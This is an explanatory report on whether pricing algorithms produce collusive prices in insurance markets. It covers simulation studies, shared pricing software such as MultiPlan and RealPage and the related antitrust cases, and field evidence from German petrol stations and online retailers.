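Customers pay £500 whether A fears punishment or has never learned what it would earn at £480. If B punishes price cuts, A has no reason to change its algorithm, but if B doesn't react, A can earn £22,000 more a year by fixing it. Any analyst who tests a lower price for long enough could discover this. Spurious collusion should therefore be less stable when firms check their software and can measure the results.

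A's gain may not last. B will lose most of its customers and may eventually fix its algorithm too, after which both earn £40,000 a year instead of £50,000. If A values a pound next year at 95p today, cutting the price leaves it worse off overall when B matches the cut for good within seven years. A patient firm that expects this might leave a faulty algorithm alone. Its high price would then no longer be a mistake, even though the algorithm had learned nothing about punishment.

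US law prohibits agreements to fix prices, not high prices as such, and Cho and Williams note that parallel pricing without an agreement is legal. Courts look for "plus factors", signs of an agreement such as regular communication or conduct against a firm's own interest. Douglas and colleagues point out that their bandits show none of these. An outsider might still mistake a failure to learn for a plus factor, because a seller that passes up a profitable price cut appears to be acting against its own interest. The economist Joseph Harrington defines collusion by its rewards and punishments. A law built on that definition could cover algorithms that had learned to punish price cuts, but not two that had never tried charging £480.

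The remedies can also conflict. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest restricting pricing algorithms' access to rivals' current prices, which would make punishment harder. This would not stop bandits from settling at high prices, since they don't use rivals' prices. The restriction could also turn some informed sellers into oblivious ones, whose prices can rise towards the monopoly level if they experiment too little.

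## What changes when learning algorithms sell insurance

No published study has tested whether learning algorithms collude when they sell insurance to consumers. In the standard experiments, every customer costs the seller the same, and each seller sees its rivals' exact prices and learns its own profit at once. None of this holds for insurers. Some of these differences make high prices less likely, and others make them more likely.

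### Dealers with better-informed clients

The closest experiment comes from finance. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) had two Q-learning algorithms act as dealers selling a risky asset. Like an insurer, a dealer sets a price before it knows what the sale will cost, and the buyer knows more than it does.

In the experiment, the asset is worth either 0 or 4 with equal probability. Each client values it at its true worth plus a personal amount that varies widely and averages zero. She buys from the cheaper dealer if the price is below her valuation, and dealers who charge the same price share the sale. Clients therefore buy more often when the asset is worth 4 and selling it costs the dealer most. The asset is worth 2 on average, but because of this adverse selection a dealer must charge 2.68 to break even, which is the competitive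 price.

Each dealer could choose from 139 prices between 1.1 and 14.9, and saw only its own profit after each client. In each of 1,000 runs of a million clients, both dealers finished on the same price. That price averaged 4.97 across the runs and was always above 2.68.

Tacit collusion can't explain these prices. The algorithms kept one profit estimate for each price and no record of past prices, so they could not learn to respond to a rival's price cut with one of their own. Colliard and colleagues argue that the algorithms failed to learn that undercutting is more profitable. If both charge 5, each earns 0.30 per client on average, and one that cuts to 4.9 earns 0.59. But an algorithm observes only its profit from each client, which at 4.9 is zero for about 70% of clients, 0.9 for 21% and 4.9 for 8%. To tell the two average profits apart at two standard errors, it would need a little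 over 100 trials of each price, and its random experiments give it only about 90. The rival's changing prices add more noise. When the researchers fixed the rival's price at 5, the algorithm did learn to charge 4.9, but only after about 46,000 clients.

A price above the rival's earns nothing every time, so an algorithm soon learns to avoid it. The value of a price just below the rival's is much harder to learn, so the two dealers tend to end up charging the same price.

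The researchers also ran a version without adverse selection, in which clients' valuations had the same spread but did not depend on the asset's worth. Dealers then quoted lower prices but made more profit on each sale. Colliard and colleagues attribute this to noise as well. With adverse selection, very profitable sales are rarer, and the variance of the undercutting dealer's profit is 1.81 instead of 2.93. Noise is probably not the whole explanation because, as they acknowledge, adverse selection also shrinks the gain from undercutting. At a price of 5, the gain works out at 0.42 per client without adverse selection and 0.29 with it. Relative to the noise, undercutting is therefore slightly easier to detect without adverse selection, at least at that price.

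Prices fell gradually as the researchers added dealers, up to ten. In standard theory, two dealers are enough to bring the price down to 2.68, but with learning algorithms, each extra dealer makes the gain from undercutting easier to detect. If ten dealers all charge 5, each earns 0.06 per client, so a dealer that cuts its price to 4.9 earns 0.53 more.

The dealers also reacted differently to rising and falling costs. After training, the researchers widened the gap between the asset's two possible values from 4 to 7 for 1,000 clients, which made adverse selection more costly. Within a few hundred clients, the dealers had raised their prices by almost 1. When the researchers narrowed the gap to 1 instead, prices did not change. By this stage the algorithms had almost stopped experimenting and updated only the estimate for the price they were charging. Higher costs lowered that estimate until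 another price had a higher one, and the algorithms switched to it. Lower costs only raised the estimate, so the price stayed the same.

An insurer whose algorithm learned this way would raise premiums soon after repair costs rose and keep them high after repair costs fell. That pattern would not prove that an algorithm was responsible, because economists have also found it in ordinary product markets, where they call it "rockets and feathers".

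### How many policies it takes to notice a gain

Insurance profits are far noisier than the dealers' profits. Suppose a new price would earn an insurer £10 more per policy, and the claims on a single policy typically vary by £2,000 around their average. The average profit on *n* policies then has a standard error of £2,000/√n. For a gain of £10 to be two standard errors from zero,

2 × 2,000 / √n = 10, so √n = 400 and n = 160,000

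This assumes the insurer already knows its average profit at the old price. If it has to measure that from claims as well, it needs 320,000 policies at each price.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Motor Insurance Claims Analysis* (2025) counts over 44 million motor policies sold in 2024, so 160,000 policies is a small part of the market, but it is a lot for one price in one customer group. An insurer with two million policies in 1,000 equal groups has 2,000 in each, and at that size it can detect only gains above about £89 per policy. It also has to wait at least a year for the claims. If insurers' algorithms learned from actual profits, they would be even more likely than the dealers to miss a profitable price cut.

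But insurers have risk models, so they can score each sale as the premium minus the policy's expected loss, rather than by its actual profit. One bad accident then does not make a price look unprofitable. The remaining noise comes from whether the customer buys. Suppose 2% of quotes lead to a sale, and a sale earns £80 after expected claims. A gain of £10 per policy is then 20p per quote, and profit per quote has a standard deviation of about £11. The insurer needs about 12,500 quotes, or 250 sales, to detect the gain. Using actual claims, it would need 160,000 sales, or eight million quotes.

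This is a strong reason to doubt that the dealers' result carries over to insurance. The pricing algorithm that esure's researchers tested already learns from predicted profits in this way.

However, if the lower price attracts drivers who cost £10 more than the model predicts, as the winner's curse would suggest, there is no gain, and checking for this against claims takes the same 160,000 policies. Using a risk model therefore makes an algorithm more likely to find profitable price cuts, but also more likely to make unprofitable ones.

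### Undercutting for cheaper customers

In the dealers' market, adverse selection affects who buys at all, while in insurance it can also affect which seller a customer chooses. If healthy people shop around more than sick people, an insurer that cuts its price attracts customers who cost less to insure than its existing ones.

*Adverse Selection and (Un)natural Monopoly in Insurance Markets* (Kong, Layton and Shepard, 2024) measured how a plan's price affects its average medical cost, using the health insurance exchange that Massachusetts ran for people on low incomes before the Affordable Care Act. Four or five insurers each offered one plan. Some enrollees paid nothing whichever plan they chose, so they served as a comparison group when prices changed from one year to the next. A $1 price cut lowered a plan's average medical cost by about $1.

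For example, suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers who pay $400 and cost $380 on average, so it earns $200,000. It then cuts its price to $390 and gains 1,250 customers.

| | Average cost after the cut | Margin per customer | Total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New customers cost the same as old ones | $380 | $10 | $112,500 |
| New customers are healthier | $370 | $20 | $225,000 |

In the second row, the insurer's margin stays at $20 after the cut and it gains customers. The same is true of any cut from a price that still earns a profit. Two insurers in this position cannot both settle at a profitable price.

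The new customers in the second row cost $290 each, $90 less than the old average. Kong and colleagues call this gap the selection wedge and estimate it at 20% to 30% of average cost in Massachusetts. An insurer can survive alongside rivals only if the markup that customers' reluctance to switch would normally allow exceeds the wedge plus fixed costs per customer. In the example that markup is about $80, less than the wedge alone, so one of two such insurers would eventually leave. In the researchers' simulations without corrective policies, only one insurer remains and charges a monopoly price.

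Adverse selection gives each insurer more to gain by undercutting the other, which makes tacit collusion harder to sustain. But it also makes a price war more damaging, which strengthens the threat of punishment and makes collusion easier to sustain. The theory alone does not determine which effect is larger. It does show that premiums can rise without collusion, when insurers compete aggressively and one then leaves the market.

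Some limits on price cutting could then help customers. In the simulations, a price floor just above the market's average cost lets three insurers survive, and risk adjustment that offsets 60% of the cost differences between customers lets two survive. Kong and colleagues provide some support from real markets, finding that the end of a federal programme that reimbursed insurers for expensive enrollees explains about 20% of the fall in the number of insurers per county between 2014–16 and 2017–18.

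The effect should be weaker in car insurance. The Massachusetts insurers set a price for each plan, while a car insurer sets a price for each driver that already reflects much of the difference in risk. New customers can cost more or less than expected only because of differences that the insurer's risk model misses.

### Insurance compared with the simulated markets

Each of the other differences can affect punishment and learning in opposite ways.

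| Feature of insurance | Effect on punishing a price cut | Effect on learning that a cut pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts last six months or a year | Makes it stronger if rivals respond within weeks | Slows it if the algorithm waits for claims |
| UK comparison websites | Rivals see only delayed averages, which makes it harder | Many customers react to small cuts, which makes it easier |
| US rate filings | Rivals can see a cut but take months to answer it | Few price changes, so little to learn from |
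| Thousands of customer groups | Harder to see where a rival has cut | Slower, unless the model shares data between groups |
| Unequal risk models | A cut looks like a different view of the risk | A successful cut may have won underestimated customers |

**Comparison websites.** The FCA's *Price comparison websites in the general insurance sector* gives the official estimate, that comparison websites sold one third of the 26.6 million UK motor policies written in 2013. The share seems to have changed little since. The Digital Comparison Association's *Written Evidence (CIM0037)*, a submission from the sites' trade body to Parliament in 2026, puts it at 33.7% of motor purchases, and at 55% to 60% of premiums from new business. Industry figures in the Financial Services Regulation Committee's *The regulation of the consumer insurance market* (2026), a House of Lords hearing with the heads of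 three comparison sites, imply a similar share of about 32%, since about 60% of car insurance customers renew and about 80% of the rest buy through a comparison site.

These sites make it easy for customers to find a lower price, but they don't show insurers the exact rival prices that Q-learning algorithms used to punish price cuts. They also bring together far more sellers than the two to four in most simulations. MoneySuperMarket compares more than 200 car policies, although several may come from one insurer. The head of Compare the Market, which earns money when people switch, told the committee that even the best insurers are rarely the cheapest more than 15% of the time. If he is right, an insurer that loses a customer to a lower quote learns almost nothing about whether a rival has started a price war.

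**Contract length and rate approval.** In the earlier example of insurers A and B, A earns £22,000 more in a year by cutting its price if B does not respond, but £10,000 a year less once B matches the cut. Contracts last a year and renewals are spread evenly, so only a twelfth of drivers choose an insurer each month. If B responds within a month, A gains about £1,800 and loses it again in just over two months of lower profits. If B needs a year to get a new rate approved, A gains the full £22,000 and takes more than two years to lose it. Quick repricing therefore supports tacit collusion in the UK, and slow rate approval hinders it in the US.

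A price cut is worth more to A than its first-year profit because some of the drivers A wins will renew. If 60% of them renew each year, they stay for two and a half years on average. UK rules against price walking limit the extra gain.

Learning by trial and error on live customers looks unrealistic. Even the faster algorithms that Frick tested had 50,000 periods to learn, and an insurer that changed its prices three times a week would need about 320 years to have as many. American insurers must generally base their prices on risk, so they could hardly file random trial prices. An algorithm would have to learn to punish price cuts mostly in a simulator, and what it learned would depend on how its designers had modelled the rivals.

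**Customer groups.** MoneySuperMarket asks for 49 pieces of information for a car quote. Even if each had only two possible answers, there would be about 560 trillion different customer profiles. A rival can cut its price for a few thousand of these and leave its other prices unchanged, so an insurer has to find the cut before it can retaliate. If it finds the cut, it can retaliate in other customer groups as well, which makes the threatened punishment larger.

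Dividing customers into groups also leaves less data for each price. Colliard and colleagues found in two cases that dealers' algorithms set less competitive prices when they had less data to learn from. When the smallest possible price step was reduced from 1 to 0.1, prices rose because the same number of trials had to cover more prices. Smaller steps lowered prices once the algorithms had proportionally more trials. In another version, two clients arrived in turn, and a dealer could base its second price on what the first client had done. Dealers were less competitive with the second client because they had fewer observations for each situation. An insurer that estimates demand with one formula for all its customers avoids much of this problem, but may treat different groups as more alike than they are.

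**Unequal risk models.** Two insurers with the same margin will often quote different premiums because they estimate the driver's expected loss differently. If each estimate is typically off by £50, independently of the other, the gap between the two quotes varies by about £71. A £20 price cut can't be distinguished from that variation in a single pair of quotes, though it would show in the average of about 50 pairs. A UK insurer that sees only the average of the five best quotes would find the cut harder to detect. If one of those five insurers cut its price by £20, the average would move by £4, and it wouldn't show which insurer was responsible. An insurer that mistook a rival's new risk model for a price cut could start a price war.

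On balance, these features make learned punishment less likely in consumer insurance than in the Q-learning experiments. They do less to rule out premiums that stay high because no algorithm has tried a lower price often enough.

### Simulated insurance and reinsurance markets

A few researchers have simulated insurance markets directly, but none of these simulations tests for collusion. *Agent-based Modeling and Simulation of Ambiguity in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary market, in which one insurer takes the whole risk, with a model of Lloyd's of London, where several insurers share each large risk. At Lloyd's, a lead insurer sets the terms and others take smaller shares on the same terms.

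Nobody knows the true chance of a catastrophe, so each of the six simulated insurers chooses one of three levels of caution every year. A more cautious insurer gives more weight to the worst forecasts, holds more capital and charges more. The program calculates each insurer's gain over the coming year for all 729 combinations and picks the most stable one. The insurers do not learn from experience, and Bi and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

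Over 50 simulated years, competition pushed premiums below what cautious insurers would have charged if their choices had been fixed. Large insurers chose to be more cautious and charge higher premiums than small ones. Premiums also tended to rise across the market after a run of catastrophes, because insurers became more cautious at about the same time. Insurers in the model have little scope to collude, since they look only one year ahead and a formula keeps each premium between 85% and 120% of a base price, but an outsider could mistake these shared increases for coordination.

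*Dynamic Reinsurance Treaty Bidding via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dong and Finlay, 2025) simulates competition between learning algorithms that sell reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Ten reinsurers bid for 10,000 artificial contracts, one at a time. Each bidder sees the contract and its own results but not the other bids. The insurer scores the bids on price and cover, and favours its current reinsurer when scores are close. The algorithms learn to raise profit while avoiding very large losses.

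The learning reinsurers earned an average profit of 9.3, compared with 6.8 for reinsurers that added a fixed percentage to the expected loss. This is a gain of about 37%, although the paper's abstract puts it at up to 15%. Claims amounted to 59% of the learning reinsurers' premiums and 68% of the others'. The learners may have picked better contracts, as Dong and Finlay suggest, or charged more for similar ones. Dong and Finlay do not calculate a competitive price, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they list the lack of collusion modelling as a limitation. The training method also lets the algorithms use information about the whole market that real competitors would not share.

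The only evidence on learning by real consumer insurers still comes from Lucarelli and Saltzman, who studied California's health insurance exchange and did not look for collusion.

*Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) uses the same two-seller market as Calvano and colleagues, with constant costs and no insurance claims, but lets the sellers use different settings. Grondin and colleagues fixed how quickly one Q-learning algorithm stopped experimenting and varied the speed of the other. The algorithm that experimented for longer earned more because it could exploit a rival that had stopped learning. Outcomes in which both sellers earned well above the competitive profit became hard to reach. This is relevant to insurers because they differ in size, data and software, which makes unequal settings the more realistic case.

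The researchers then tried a more flexible algorithm, which used a neural network and took account of the last ten periods. It began with 4,000 records of past prices, much as an insurer could begin with its own quote history, and gave more weight to recent data whenever its profit dropped. It adapted quickly to a rival whose prices were fixed, and also coped when the rival suddenly cut its price almost to the competitive level. A version that the researchers had programmed to value the rival's profit as well as its own could reach high prices for both sellers without matching settings. An insurer would have to choose that goal deliberately.

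Grondin and colleagues also point out that sellers could end up with matching algorithms more simply, by all getting the same trained algorithm from one supplier.

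## Rival insurers using the same pricing software

Two insurers can also reach the same high price by getting it from the same software vendor. Suppose insurers A and B each send the vendor their quotes, sales and claims, and the vendor advises both to charge £500, the monopoly price. If both follow the advice, they charge that price from the first day, without either having to learn how the other reacts to a price cut.

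In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, rivals coordinate through a common third party. Here the vendor is the hub, the insurers are the spokes, and an understanding among the insurers is the rim. US courts look for a rim because a contract between one insurer and its vendor is normal business, even if every rival has signed a similar one.

Joseph Harrington argues in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* (2026) that a data company is better placed to coordinate a cartel than an ordinary supplier. It can adjust the cartel's price for each customer group, see the prices its clients actually charge, and cut off a client that ignores its advice. That would matter most in insurance, because a vendor with its clients' premiums and loss estimates could tell a cut in margin from a lower estimate of risk, which the insurers themselves can't do.

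The software's legitimate benefits also help a cartel. In the earlier example, A earns £22,000 more in a year by undercutting B. If undercutting B meant losing software that adds £15,000 to A's profit, A would gain only £7,000. Useful software can therefore support a larger markup, and firms also have an innocent reason to buy it.

### A vendor that only wants to sell software

Shared software can change prices even if nobody colludes. Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, models a vendor that offers an algorithm to two competing firms for a flat fee. The algorithm adjusts the price to changes in demand that the firms can't track themselves. The vendor sets the fee to maximise its revenue. If both firms subscribe, the most it can charge each one is the firm's profit as a subscriber minus the profit it would make if it dropped out and its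 rival stayed.

In Harrington's numerical example, a firm sells

*a* − own price + 0.6 × rival's price

where *a* varies evenly between 80 and 120, and each unit costs 10 to supply. Without the software, both firms charge 78.57, while the monopoly price averages 130. If the software charged the monopoly price, two subscribers would earn 5,843 each on average. But a firm that dropped out and charged 94 would earn 7,056, so the vendor could not sell to both.

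The vendor does better with an algorithm that still charges 78.57 on average but responds to demand as strongly as a monopolist would. It charges from 53.57 when demand is weakest to 103.57 when demand is strongest, while the firms' own algorithms would charge from 64.29 to 92.86. Customers are worse off at the same average price because they pay more when they most want to buy.

In this model, the average price rises when demand hardly varies. The software is then worth buying because it commits a firm to a higher price, which leads the rival to raise its price too. The table uses the same example with *a* fixed at 100.

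| | Subscriber's price | Rival's price | Subscriber's profit before the fee | Rival's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither firm subscribes | 78.57 | 78.57 | 4,702 | 4,702 |
| One firm subscribes | 86.10 | 80.83 | 4,748 | 5,017 |

The firm without the software gains almost seven times as much as the firm that buys it. The firm without it has not agreed to anything, and raises its price only because its rival now charges more. The result depends on the subscriber being unable to override the software, though insurers often could, and on the rival knowing how the software sets prices.

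*The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) models firms that can reject the recommended prices. The vendor again does not raise the average price, and the price responds more strongly to demand as more firms subscribe. In insurance, this would mean higher premiums for customers who rarely shop around and lower ones for those who do. Harrington discloses that a defendant in litigation over such software had retained him but did not fund this study.

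These models suggest a way to detect an agreement. If firms subscribe independently, subscribers' average price should not change as more rivals subscribe, but under an agreement it should rise. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, a summary of Harrington's research, adds that colluding subscribers charge more on average than non-subscribers. This price gap is weaker evidence, because it also appears in the table above, where there is no agreement.

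Evidence from real markets comes from outside insurance. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026), a study of electricity markets, cites findings that pricing algorithms raised margins at competing petrol stations and that shared software for setting apartment rents took competitors' profits into account. *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, a theoretical paper by Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, finds that prices move together more closely when a vendor may use one client's data to set another's prices.

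### How insurers reprice out-of-network bills

The main antitrust case involving insurers concerns MultiPlan, a US company that renamed itself Claritev in 2025. Doctors and hospitals accuse it and its insurer clients of colluding to hold down payments for medical care, not of raising premiums. The alleged cartel consists of buyers, who would profit from low prices.

American health insurers agree prices in advance with the doctors and hospitals in their networks, but not with those outside them. Matthew Kennelly, the federal judge in Chicago hearing the case, describes in *Case Management Order No. 14* (2025) how insurers used to settle out-of-network bills. They looked up the usual charge for the service in that area and typically offered 80% to 90% of it. The doctor could accept the money and bill the patient for the rest, which is called balance billing.

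Suppose a doctor charges $1,000 and the usual charge is $900. Under the old method, an insurer might pay $720 and leave the patient with a bill for $280. MultiPlan's Data iSight algorithm might set the price at $300, based on the estimated cost of the service and the median payment for similar ones. MultiPlan then offers the doctor $300 if she agrees not to bill the patient for the rest. She can refuse and seek payment from the patient and the insurer herself, but the plaintiffs allege that providers accept the first offer more than 95% of the time.

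MultiPlan's fee is a percentage of the reduction in the bill, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*. If the fee were 10%, MultiPlan would earn $70 for cutting the $1,000 bill to $300 and $28 for cutting it to $720. Harrington's 2022 model rules out fees tied to clients' profits, because a vendor paid that way would gain by managing a cartel. MultiPlan's fee gives it a similar incentive, although charging a share of savings is also an ordinary way to sell cost-cutting services.

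Many of the companies involved administer plans for employers, who pay for the care. Lower payments to doctors save the employer money, and it may pass some of the savings on to its workers, so premiums could fall. Kennelly held that this would not excuse price fixing, because the law also protects sellers from a buyers' cartel.

### The alleged agreement

UnitedHealth once owned Ingenix, the database that insurers used to look up usual charges. After a New York investigation, UnitedHealth agreed in 2009 to close it and help fund an independent replacement, FAIR Health. Several insurers had to use FAIR Health for at least five years. Cigna's obligation ended in early 2015, and it began using MultiPlan on April 1, 2015. According to Arizona, UnitedHealth started using MultiPlan in 2016, Aetna in November 2018 and Humana in 2020. More than 700 payers eventually signed up with MultiPlan, which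 handled over 80% of out-of-network payments in 2019.

Arizona and the private plaintiffs allege that insurers give MultiPlan confidential claims, pricing and billing data for use in its algorithm. Kennelly was not persuaded that the algorithm uses confidential data, because MultiPlan's own papers describe its inputs as public. But he found it plausible that MultiPlan passed information between insurers in other ways. MultiPlan allegedly told UnitedHealth enough to work out how its rivals calculated payments, and offered to bring it back into "alignment" with them. MultiPlan's papers also described the limits that clients typically set, such as paying no more than 250% of the Medicare rate for hospital stays.

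The plaintiffs' case for a rim depends on the risk an insurer takes by paying doctors less than its rivals do. Doctors might turn its patients away, and its customers might then switch to another insurer. Kennelly accepted that an insurer would plausibly take this risk only if it expected the others to pay less too. He compared the arrangement to one in a 1942 Supreme Court case, in which distributors signed separate contracts letting the manufacturer Masonite set their minimum prices. Each distributor knew it was joining a larger scheme, and the Supreme Court treated this as price fixing.

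The defendants reply that paying less saves an insurer money whatever its rivals do, so each insurer had its own reason to sign up. The slow adoption gives this some support, since Cigna used MultiPlan for more than three years before Aetna joined. Kennelly answered that doctors and patients take time to notice low payments, and that UnitedHealth and some Blue Cross insurers had joined by about 2016.

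The insurers also argue that they can customise the algorithm and ignore its results, and that MultiPlan is just another way to calculate a payment. Kennelly held that an agreement to keep payments within a low range is still price fixing, even if the exact amounts differ. He also pointed to a contract that barred Aetna from reducing a rate MultiPlan had negotiated.

Harrington's test could help here if its direction is reversed. If insurers have an agreement, those already using MultiPlan should pay even less as others start using it. A fall in the market average would be weak evidence of an agreement, because each new user would lower the average just by switching to a method that produces lower payments.

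### The courts so far

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (March 27, 2025) takes no position on the facts but argues that rivals can violate antitrust law by jointly using an algorithm for starting prices, even if their final prices differ. It also argues that sharing sensitive information through an intermediary can be as illegal as sharing it directly. A vendor's sales pitch can amount to an invitation to collude if the vendor tells each client that rivals have heard the same pitch and hints that the software will help them avoid competing. Arizona similarly alleges that MultiPlan told UnitedHealth that seven of its top ten competitors already used the tool.

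A New York judge, Hector Gonzalez, however, dismissed similar antitrust claims by Long Island Anesthesiologists against UnitedHealthcare and MultiPlan on April 7, according to the judgment attached to the practice's *Notice of Appeal* (2025). He reasoned that the practice was really complaining about lower payments, which are not illegal in themselves, as BenefitsPRO reports in *The MultiPlan MDL* (2025).

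On June 3, 2025, Kennelly refused to dismiss the antitrust and consumer protection claims in the main case but dismissed the unjust enrichment claims. At this stage he had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the ruling means only that their account is plausible. The defendants argued that doctors suffer no direct harm because they can bill their patients. Kennelly answered that the ban on balance billing leaves most doctors with little choice but to accept the insurer's payment.

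In February 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, also ruled against the anaesthesiologists. Its decision doesn't bind Kennelly, whose court is in another circuit. The cases also differ because the New York practice sued a single insurer and its vendor, while the Chicago plaintiffs allege an agreement among many insurers.

Other courts are considering similar claims. *Out-of-network pricing lawsuits test MultiPlan, Zelis business models* (2026), from the healthcare finance association HFMA, reports that a Massachusetts judge let a case proceed in late March 2026 against five insurers and Zelis, another repricing company. Zelis says the suit has no merit. Arizona's 2026 complaint against MultiPlan and eight insurers relies on state antitrust and consumer fraud law. It alleges that doctors do sometimes bill patients for the unpaid balance, which is in tension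 with the private plaintiffs' claim that the ban stops them.

The rulings of summer 2026 mostly favoured the providers. Kennelly rejected the insurers' "unclean hands" defence, which argued that improper billing by doctors should limit what the doctors can recover. On June 26, the court said that plaintiffs who had originally sued only MultiPlan could add 17 insurers as defendants, according to HFMA's *MultiPlan antitrust litigation gains momentum after rulings for providers*. The first trial had been due in December 2027, but by July 2026 HFMA was projecting that the 36 test cases would go to trial in early 2028.

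The claims company HealthLGX made a broader allegation in a lawsuit filed on July 9, 2026. It says low payments by MultiPlan's clients pulled down FAIR Health's benchmarks, so insurers that never used MultiPlan also paid less (Romero 2026, *New lawsuit accuses MultiPlan, insurers of out-of-network pricing "cartel"*). This would be a second way for shared software to affect firms that don't use it. But the benchmarks Kennelly describes are based on what doctors charge, not what insurers pay, so the argument works for them only if doctors also lowered their charges.

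The plaintiffs say their damages could exceed $100 billion before the automatic tripling under antitrust law. That figure is hard to assess. MultiPlan's savings don't measure the harm because the company calculates them from doctors' original bills, which can be far above competitive prices. Claritev says it is confident of its legal position and that the lawsuits will only raise healthcare costs for employers and patients, according to HFMA's *The latest on providers' landmark antitrust suit alleging price fixing by MultiPlan* (2025).

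### The RealPage settlement

RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents to competing landlords, faced a similar case on the selling side. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging among other things that landlords shared confidential data through the software. In November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement with these main terms:

- RealPage may not use rivals' confidential data when its software recommends a rent.
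- It may train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old.
- It must remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts or aligned rivals' prices.
- A court-appointed monitor checks that it complies.

RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate class action by tenants, the landlord Greystar and 25 other property companies agreed to pay more than $141 million.

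The same limits on data would probably achieve less against MultiPlan. If Data iSight uses only public data, as MultiPlan maintains, the limits would not change its calculations. The stronger allegations concern what MultiPlan's staff told insurers about their rivals, so a remedy would have to restrict those conversations.

### Pooled loss data and the antitrust exemption

Insurers were sharing data long before they had pricing algorithms. US insurers send their claims records to rating organisations, which combine them and publish averages. The largest for car and home insurance is the Insurance Services Office, now part of Verisk. Insurers that rely on the same averages make the same errors, as they would with a shared risk model, but the averages also let small companies compete in lines of insurance where their own data would be nearly useless.

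Until about 1990, the organisation also published advisory rates that included expenses and profit. It then switched to publishing only expected losses and the cost of settling claims, and left each insurer to add its other expenses and profit. If the published figure is $300, an insurer that multiplies it by 1.25 charges $375 and one that multiplies it by 1.40 charges $420. An advisory rate of $400 would have given both insurers an obvious common price.

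Pooling on this scale might have broken antitrust law without special protection. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal antitrust laws applied to insurers. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which exempts the "business of insurance" to the extent that state law regulates it. The exemption does not cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation.

The exemption gives MultiPlan's clients little protection. In 1979 the Supreme Court decided that a health insurer's price agreements with pharmacies were not the business of insurance, and agreements on payments to doctors look similar. In January 2021 Congress also removed most of the exemption for health insurers, while still allowing them to pool past loss data.

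Car and home insurers still have the federal antitrust exemption for the business of insurance, and setting premiums is central to that business. If several of them followed one vendor's recommended premiums, a federal price-fixing case against them might fail where the same case against landlords would succeed. State law could still prohibit the practice. Many states forbid insurers from agreeing to follow a rating organisation's rates, California applies its own antitrust law to insurers, and some states have begun to regulate pricing algorithms directly.

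## Measuring and regulating algorithmic pricing

No published field study has measured how pricing algorithms affect insurance premiums. Evidence from real markets comes mostly from petrol, online shopping and rented housing, and even there it is scarce, according to *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*. Competition authorities rely on the same few studies, so it matters how those studies were done.

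### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public database. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these prices to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so they tried to infer which ones had from their prices.

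Clark and Ershov (2023), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the four economists, explains the method. For each station, they found the week when its behaviour shifted most sharply on each of four measures: the number of price changes a day, the speed of its response to rivals, its sensitivity to crude oil prices and its sensitivity to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifts fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

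Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for example by having better managers. To deal with this, the economists predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. They reasoned that head offices help to pay for new technology, and that a head office's decision has little to do with conditions at any one station. But a head office might change other things at the same time, such as who sets the prices, and the method would then attribute the effects of both changes to the software.

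Adopting the pricing software raised margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. Better demand prediction alone should have helped monopolists too, so this pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

The estimated size of the effect changed between versions of the study. The table compares a January 2021 draft with Clark and Ershov's summary of the version the journal accepted.

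| | 2021 draft | Accepted version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measures of pricing behaviour | 3 | 4 |
| Stations classed as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
| Average rise in margins after adoption | About 9% | About 15% |
| Rise where every station in a small market adopted | About 38% | Almost 40% |

The estimated average effect depends a good deal on how the economists identified adopters, but the estimated effect of adoption by every station barely changes. The 28% figure that Bichler and colleagues repeat in their survey matches a 2020 draft. In the 2021 draft, the 38% rise equalled 3.2 cents a litre, and margins did not change in markets where only one of two stations adopted.

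After both stations had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price. Their responses to price rises did not change. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted, which Assad and colleagues took as a sign that the algorithms were learning not to undercut. The delay is consistent with learning, but a station that changed its price ten times a day would make only 3,650 changes in a year, and Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands. The software must therefore have learned much faster than Q-learning does, followed fixed rules, or come from the same vendor.

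The data don't show whether neighbouring stations used the same software, and Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to carry out a census to find out. This also matters for Harrington's test, in which a sign of an illegal agreement is that subscribers' prices rise as more rivals subscribe. Margins at German stations followed that pattern, but this would point to an agreement only if the stations shared a vendor.

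### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay (2023) studied five large online retailers of allergy medicines in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*. The details below come from a 2021 version of the paper. Two of the retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday morning. Compared with the fastest retailer, the daily one charged 10% more for the same products and the weekly ones about 30% more.

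Pricing algorithms can raise prices without collusion. A seller that changes its prices slowly knows that a faster rival will respond to any price it sets, so cutting its price wins few customers. *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* (Brown and MacKay, Brookings) gives the example of a fast seller whose software always charges $3 less than its rival. Without the software, both would charge $15. With it, the slow seller knows that if it charges $15, its rival will charge $12, so it might charge $20 instead, and the fast seller then charges $17. Customers pay more at both shops, although the fast seller appears to be competing hard.

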